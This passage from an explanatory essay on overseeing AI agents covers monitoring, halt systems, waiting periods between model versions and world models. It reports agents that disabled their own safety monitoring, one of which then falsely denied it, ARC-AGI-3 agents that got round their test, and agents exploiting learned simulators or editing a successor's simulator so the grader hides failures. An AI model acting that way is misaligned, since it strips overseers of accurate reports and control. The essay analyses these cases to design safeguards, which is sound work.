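Unlike a human review team, this kind of monitoring can grow with the number of agents. It works less well if models stop writing their reasoning in readable text, and it doesn't work at all if the agents can interfere with it. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the company thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

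For oversight, the agents' motive matters less than the access they had. LeCun blamed the Hugging Face hack on badly designed sandboxes, and a monitor that agents can weaken is a similar flaw. The remedy, much as with the Darwin Gödel Machine's missing markers, is to keep the safeguard and everything it reads outside the agents' control.

OpenAI also has a central system for stopping models. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system covers every research workload in which a model produces output, and halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system goes down, the models' output stops too, so an agent couldn't gain anything by crashing it. This safeguard doesn't help if a monitor keeps running but becomes less sensitive. Developers could test for that by regularly feeding the monitor examples of known bad behaviour and checking that it raises the alarm.

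The 35 seconds start when a person or program decides to intervene. If 1,000 agents each act every five seconds, they take 7,000 more actions before they stop, in addition to any they took before the monitor detected a problem. That may be acceptable inside a sandbox, where most actions only change temporary files. A shutdown that slow would be useless for the warehouse arm, which needs a brake that works in a fraction of a second without contacting a central server.

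### A waiting period between versions

Laws could also slow the pace at which one model version follows another. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues for slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes that a company that trains a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities be required to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. A government agency could make the wait much longer.

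Amodei opposes a general pause. He thinks it is infeasible and would delay great benefits, and that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Anthropic is trying a voluntary 14-day wait.

A 60-day wait doesn't slow research by 60 days, because the company can go on using its previous model. Suppose the new model would make research $s$ times as fast as the old one, and the wait lasts $w$ days. The work that the old model does in that time would have taken the new model only $w/s$ days, so the wait costs

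$w\left(1 - \dfrac{1}{s}\right)$

If the new model is 10% faster than the last, a 60-day wait delays progress by about five and a half days. If it is twice as fast, the delay is 30 days. The delay is therefore longer when each model is a big improvement on the last, which is when people most need extra time. The delays also add up over successive models.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use a detailed forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to calculate how long a waiting period would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI). They find that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. Amodei had written that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and they point out that his proposal wouldn't delay ASI that long.

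Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gets similar results in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). A 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. This assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. The two analyses use the same forecasting model, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the model is right.

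Lifland supports a waiting period but wants a longer one. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States doesn't have that long a lead over China, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is harsher. He had compared Amodei's first essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and now says 85 would have been fairer than 50.

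The disagreement is mostly about how far away a solution to alignment is. Waiting 60 to 90 days per model could help a lot if a few more months of testing would reveal the important problems, but it would mainly postpone the danger if nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligent system safe.

A rule could also depend on evidence instead of dates. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to document their safeguards before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI admits it can't yet make its safety arguments as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power companies use for AI research, partly because it is so easy to dispute whether a model is safe enough.

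### Would such rules reach a world-model developer?

Most of these proposals target large language models, so the warehouse arm's developer could probably ignore them. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and its heaviest duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million, according to TensorFeed. LeWorldModel trains on a single graphics processor. Even at $10^{15}$ operations a second for ten hours, that processor would do $3.6 \times 10^{19}$ operations, and the law's threshold is almost three million times higher.

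Amodei's waiting period wouldn't apply either, because the arm doesn't do AI research. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes OpenAI's suggestion of shared safety thresholds based partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that predicts the position of boxes has no perplexity score.

This is reasonable for a small warehouse robot, because its dangers are local and ordinary rules on machinery and workplace safety suit it better. The gap would matter more for a world model that could predict people and plan over months, which LeCun hopes to build. A developer might train one with enough computing power to cross the legal threshold, but a more efficient method could produce a dangerous model with less.

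Self-improving coding agents could escape oversight in a similar way. The Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its benchmark score without training a model. A threshold on training computation wouldn't detect that improvement, and a waiting period that starts when training ends might never begin. Regulators could address this by testing the whole agent, including its scaffold, and starting the waiting period whenever its capabilities rise significantly.

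### What people can undo

Oversight can be slower where mistakes are easy to reverse. If the repair agent breaks the login page, its developers can restore the old code in minutes, and validated rollback gives them a way to choose which version to restore. If it deletes customer records, the developers can recover them from a backup. But if it sends those records to a stranger, restoring the code does not undo the leak, because the stranger still has them.

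The arm's mistakes vary just as much in severity. If it puts a box on the wrong shelf, someone can move it. Dropping a box of glasses costs money, and a person whose hand it crushes may never fully heal.

The two systems differ more in how easily people can delay irreversible actions. A repair agent can work at full speed in a sandbox, and its patches can wait overnight for a reviewer without getting worse. If developers require a person's approval for the few actions that reach outside the sandbox, such as sending data or changing a live database, how fast the agent acts hardly matters.

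A robot arm holding a heavy box can't always wait for approval, since stopping halfway might be more dangerous than finishing. Its engineers have to allow for the delay when they design its movements, for instance by making it slow down near people. Halving its speed from 1 metre per second to 0.5 cuts the stopping distance in the earlier example from 20 centimetres to 7.5.

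## What happens when one system is both?

The warehouse arm plans with a world model, and the repair agent edits its own program. One system could do both, and a capable coding agent may already contain a world model that nobody designed. If so, both categories have a world model, and they differ in where it is and how the system uses it.

### A proof that general agents contain world models

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that reliably achieves varied multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment. An outsider can reconstruct that model from the agent's choices alone.

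The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and rules that don't change. The agent always sees the current state and can eventually get from any state to any other. It never acts at random. Its goals are sequences of up to $n$ subgoals, such as "reach this state next" or "reach that state eventually", and a goal can include alternatives. For each goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

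Let $P$ be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state, and let $\hat{P}$ be the reconstructed value. Then

$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\dfrac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$

The reconstruction becomes more accurate as the agent fails less often or handles longer goals. For the grip that slips with probability 0.05, the error is at most about 0.03 if the agent has $\delta = 0.1$ and handles goals of up to 101 subgoals. For the same agent and goals, the error for an event with probability 0.001 can be almost 0.005, nearly five times the probability. A competent agent may therefore encode little about rare events, including many of the accidents a safety reviewer cares about.

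The reconstruction works by offering the agent bets. For example, the arm has to grip a box from the top 100 times, but first it must press one of two buttons. The left button wins if the box slips at most $r$ times, and the right button wins if it slips more than that. With $r = 4$, the right button wins 56% of the time, but with $r = 5$, the left button wins 62% of the time. An ideal agent therefore switches buttons at $r = 5$, which implies a slip probability of about 5 in 100. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome gives the whole model.

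Agents with only immediate goals are an exception. To get a box onto the shelf in the next step, an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities.

They also tested the reconstruction in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the average error was still low and fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

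*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random or can't see the full state. The failure rate must now be below one half, since otherwise an agent that chose between the buttons by tossing a coin would qualify. The extension to hidden states is weaker than it sounds, because its goals refer to the true state and have no deadline. An agent can therefore achieve a goal by wandering at random, without noticing that it has succeeded. Cifuentes notes that the result might not hold if agents were penalized for taking longer.

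### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't show that the agent searches its model. A table listing the best action for every history and goal would satisfy the assumptions. An outsider could work out the probabilities from the points where the listed action changes, although the table never predicts or plans anything. To find out whether a network has learned to search, researchers have to look inside it, as Bush and colleagues did with their Sokoban agents.

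It also doesn't show that people can read the model. The reconstruction needs a predefined list of states, and the number of transition probabilities quickly becomes unmanageable as that list grows. The test environment had 2,000, while one with a million states and ten actions would have ten trillion. Richens and colleagues hope that better versions of the method will help overseers extract models from capable agents, but an agent that deliberately failed some of the goals would no longer meet the competence assumption.

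The assumption that every state is reachable from every other is also a problem for safety, because it excludes permanent damage, such as a smashed box of glasses or a crushed hand. *What Capable Agents Must Know*, a 2026 paper with related theorems, adds that no such result can guarantee that an agent distinguishes between states that its goals never test, such as shelves with and without a worker's hand behind a box.

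A repair agent works in a far messier environment than the theorem describes, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to it. But the theorem makes it plausible that an agent that can handle long and varied software tasks has learned a good deal about what its commands will do. Some developers now teach agents this directly.

### A language model that predicts what code will do

Meta's *CWM* (2025) describes a language model with 32 billion parameters, trained partly on recordings of running programs. Meta traced more than 120 million Python functions and recorded the local variables after each line. If the variable `address` holds "ann+shop@example.com" and the next line is `name = address.split("+")[0]`, for example, the model should predict that `name` will hold "ann".

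The developers also used three million recordings of agents working in software repositories, including failed attempts, because even failures show how a computer responds to commands. The finished model solved 65.8% of SWE-bench Verified when it could generate several patches and submit the highest-ranked one. *Debugging code world models* (2026) and *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) continue this line of work.

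Here the same weights predict what code will do and choose what code to write. After the model had learned to predict, Meta's developers trained it by reinforcement learning on coding and mathematics, so rewards could change its predictions too. The warehouse arm's predictor, by contrast, learns only from prediction errors. But as long as real tests supply the reward, wrongly predicting that a patch will work earns the model no reward, because the patch fails the tests.

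*SWE-World* (2026) removes that protection to reduce computing. Its agents browse and edit real files but don't run the code. One learned model predicts what the code would output, and another predicts the final test report and gives the reward. A patch for the plus-sign bug that looked right but crashed could therefore receive the full reward. Running the real tests would expose the mistake, and for most software this takes little computing power.

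### A world model written as a program

A coding agent can also write its world model as an ordinary program. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes an agent for ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. The agent writes a Python program that predicts what each move will do. It replays its past moves in the program and fixes the code wherever the predictions don't match what happened, then simplifies the code and uses it to plan. A separate program can carry out the plan one move at a time and stop as soon as the game differs from the prediction. With GPT-5.5, the agent solved 15 of the 25 public games.

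This kind of world model is much easier to read than a latent vector. If the program contains a rule that red blocks can't move, a reviewer can find it and test it. The replay check is less reassuring, because a program that memorised every recorded move would pass it but be useless for new ones. Rodionov tells the agent to replace special cases with general rules, which makes memorising less likely but doesn't prove that the rules are right.

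Agents in earlier versions of this setup sometimes found better sources of information than their own world models. One apparently started a second copy of the game, where it could try moves without affecting its score. Another seems to have downloaded a record of the game from the internet. Rodionov blocked both methods and discarded the results. A system that plans with a world model can evidently still look for ways around its test.

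*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) reports a follow-up experiment comparing the full design with simpler ones. Every version had the same coding tools, but they differed in what they had to maintain. The scores below reward solving levels in few moves.

| Model and effort | Written description only | Executable model | Executable model, simplified and checked |
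|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 74.8 |

The full design scored highest every time, but it used roughly two to three times as many resources as the version with only a written description. With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort, the description-only version completed all 183 levels, though the model came out after the games did and may have seen them in training. Still, developers may not build a readable world model for performance alone, and they may have to use extra resources if they want one for oversight.

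### Practice in a learned simulator

An agent can also improve by practising inside a world model, as the *Doom* agent did. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) describes newer robot systems in which the world model and the policy improve together. *SIMA 2* (2025) trains agents in virtual worlds, using one Gemini-based model to set the tasks and another to score the attempts.

Mao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?*, measured what happens when the simulator also supplies the reward. Their agent had to find and buy products in WebShop, a simulated online shop. In some runs it practised in WebShop's ordinary program. In others, a language model predicted each web page and decided whether the purchase met the customer's requirements. After 150 updates, the agent trained in the ordinary program succeeded on 63.5% of the test tasks,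 the one trained in the learned simulator on 56.5%, and the one trained with the best mixture of the two on 68.5%.

The researchers then replayed the simulated purchases in the ordinary program. They counted a false success when the simulator accepted a purchase that the program rejected. The agent had 37 false successes in 1,024 attempts after 30 updates, and 131 after 75 updates. The number of false failures hardly changed. An agent that succeeds more often has more chances to produce false successes, but this agent's success rate seems to have risen too little to explain the whole increase. On separate test tasks, its real success rate was 29.5% after 30 updates and between 41% and 49% at the two nearest later measurements.

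How much damage a false success does depends on the other attempts at the same task. The training method compares eight attempts and reinforces those with above-average rewards. Ignoring differences in length, the strength of the push for attempt $i$ is

$A_i = \dfrac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$

where $r_i$ is its reward, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If seven attempts fail and the simulator wrongly accepts the eighth, that attempt gets a push of about 2.6, when the right value is zero. If the simulator wrongly accepts all eight, their rewards are equal and none gets a push.

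Correcting the false successes in a random half of the groups raised final performance from 45.0% to 60.5% in one pair of runs. Correcting the false failures as well gave only 55.0%, so differences of a few points probably mean little. Which type of error is more common also varies. In ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, Mao and colleagues found more false failures than false successes.

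In this experiment, the agent could exploit the simulator but couldn't edit it.

### When an agent edits its successor's simulator

*SimEX* (Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues, 2026) gave a coding agent that power. The agent builds a simulator of a robot's workspace from a photograph, invents practice tasks and writes the code that decides whether each attempt succeeded. It uses all three to improve a "toolbox" of robot skills. The agent then gets five trials on the real robot. After each trial, it can correct the simulator and compare possible repairs in it. The robot succeeded in 26 of 30 final trials at moving plates, folding towels and scanning barcodes, while the best competing method succeeded in three.

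The real trials stop the agent from relying entirely on its own tests. The following example, with invented numbers, shows what could happen without real trials if a coding agent maintained both the warehouse arm's control software and the simulator used to train and test it.

1. The agent notices that the simulator spends most of its time on boxes settling after the gripper releases them. It cuts the settling time from two seconds to a fifth of a second. The edit looks like an ordinary speed improvement.
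2. The agent trains a successor in the faster simulator. Some attempts leave a box hanging over the edge of the shelf. A real box would tip and fall within a second, but the simulation ends sooner and records a success. These placements are also quicker, so training reinforces them.
3. The agent tests the successor in the same simulator. It scores 98%, because the short settling time hides the falls during testing too.
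4. The previous version scored 90%, so the system keeps the successor and the edited simulator.
5. The agent looks through the logs for failures to fix. They contain no fallen boxes, so it works on something else.

At step 2, the simulator's mistake is a case of model exploitation. At step 3, it has also become a mistake in the grader. Let $J_k$ be the success rate of version $k$ on the real arm and $b_k$ the amount by which its simulator overstates that rate. The score is $J_k + b_k$, so the change in score from one version to the next is

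$(J_{k+1} - J_k) + (b_{k+1} - b_k)$

If the old version's score was accurate and the new version actually succeeds only 30% of the time, the first term is −60 points and the second is +68. The system measures only their sum, an improvement of eight points, and can't separate the two terms because both scores came from simulators.

No camera frame corrects the mistake in this loop, and the exploit earns a reward, just as successfully tricking a grader would. Testing the successor 10,000 more times would only measure the misleading 98% more precisely. As with the missing markers, all of this can happen without the agent intending it.

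Neither experiment tests all of this argument. Mao and colleagues showed that false successes increased when a fixed simulator supplied the reward. Hu and colleagues let an agent edit its simulator, but real trials corrected it. A test of the whole loop would let an agent edit the simulator for several generations while researchers secretly measured each version in the real environment.

### Which checks would reveal the error?

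An obvious check is to run the new version in the old simulator. In the invented example, this would work.

| | Old simulator | Edited simulator | Real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| New version | 30% | 98% | 30% |

But a good edit could produce the same disagreement between simulators. If the old simulator had the wrong friction and the agent corrected it, the new version might do badly in the old simulator and well on the real arm. Finding out which simulator is right requires testing on the real arm.

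A few real trials can be enough to reveal a large error. If the new version succeeds 30% of the time, the chance that it passes five trials in a row is about 0.2%. Hu and colleagues tested the toolbox in a second, separately written simulator in place of the real robot. On the barcode tasks, its success rate began near zero despite long practice in the first simulator, then improved sharply after one trial and one repair.

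The agent must not control how the trials are scored. In *SimEX*, the agent also judges whether the corrected simulator matches the recording of a real trial, so it could accept a poor match. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of coding agents for robots, describes a safer arrangement in which the objective and the evaluation command are fixed, and the agents that edit the code don't measure the results.

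Another survey, *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), raises the possibility of keeping a retrained world model only if the policy trained in it does better on later real tasks, which it describes as something current systems leave open. This rule would reject the edited simulator in the example, because the real success rate fell, but it would be much less useful against a rare danger. If the new policy injured someone once in 1,000 attempts, five real trials would have about a 0.5% chance of revealing it.
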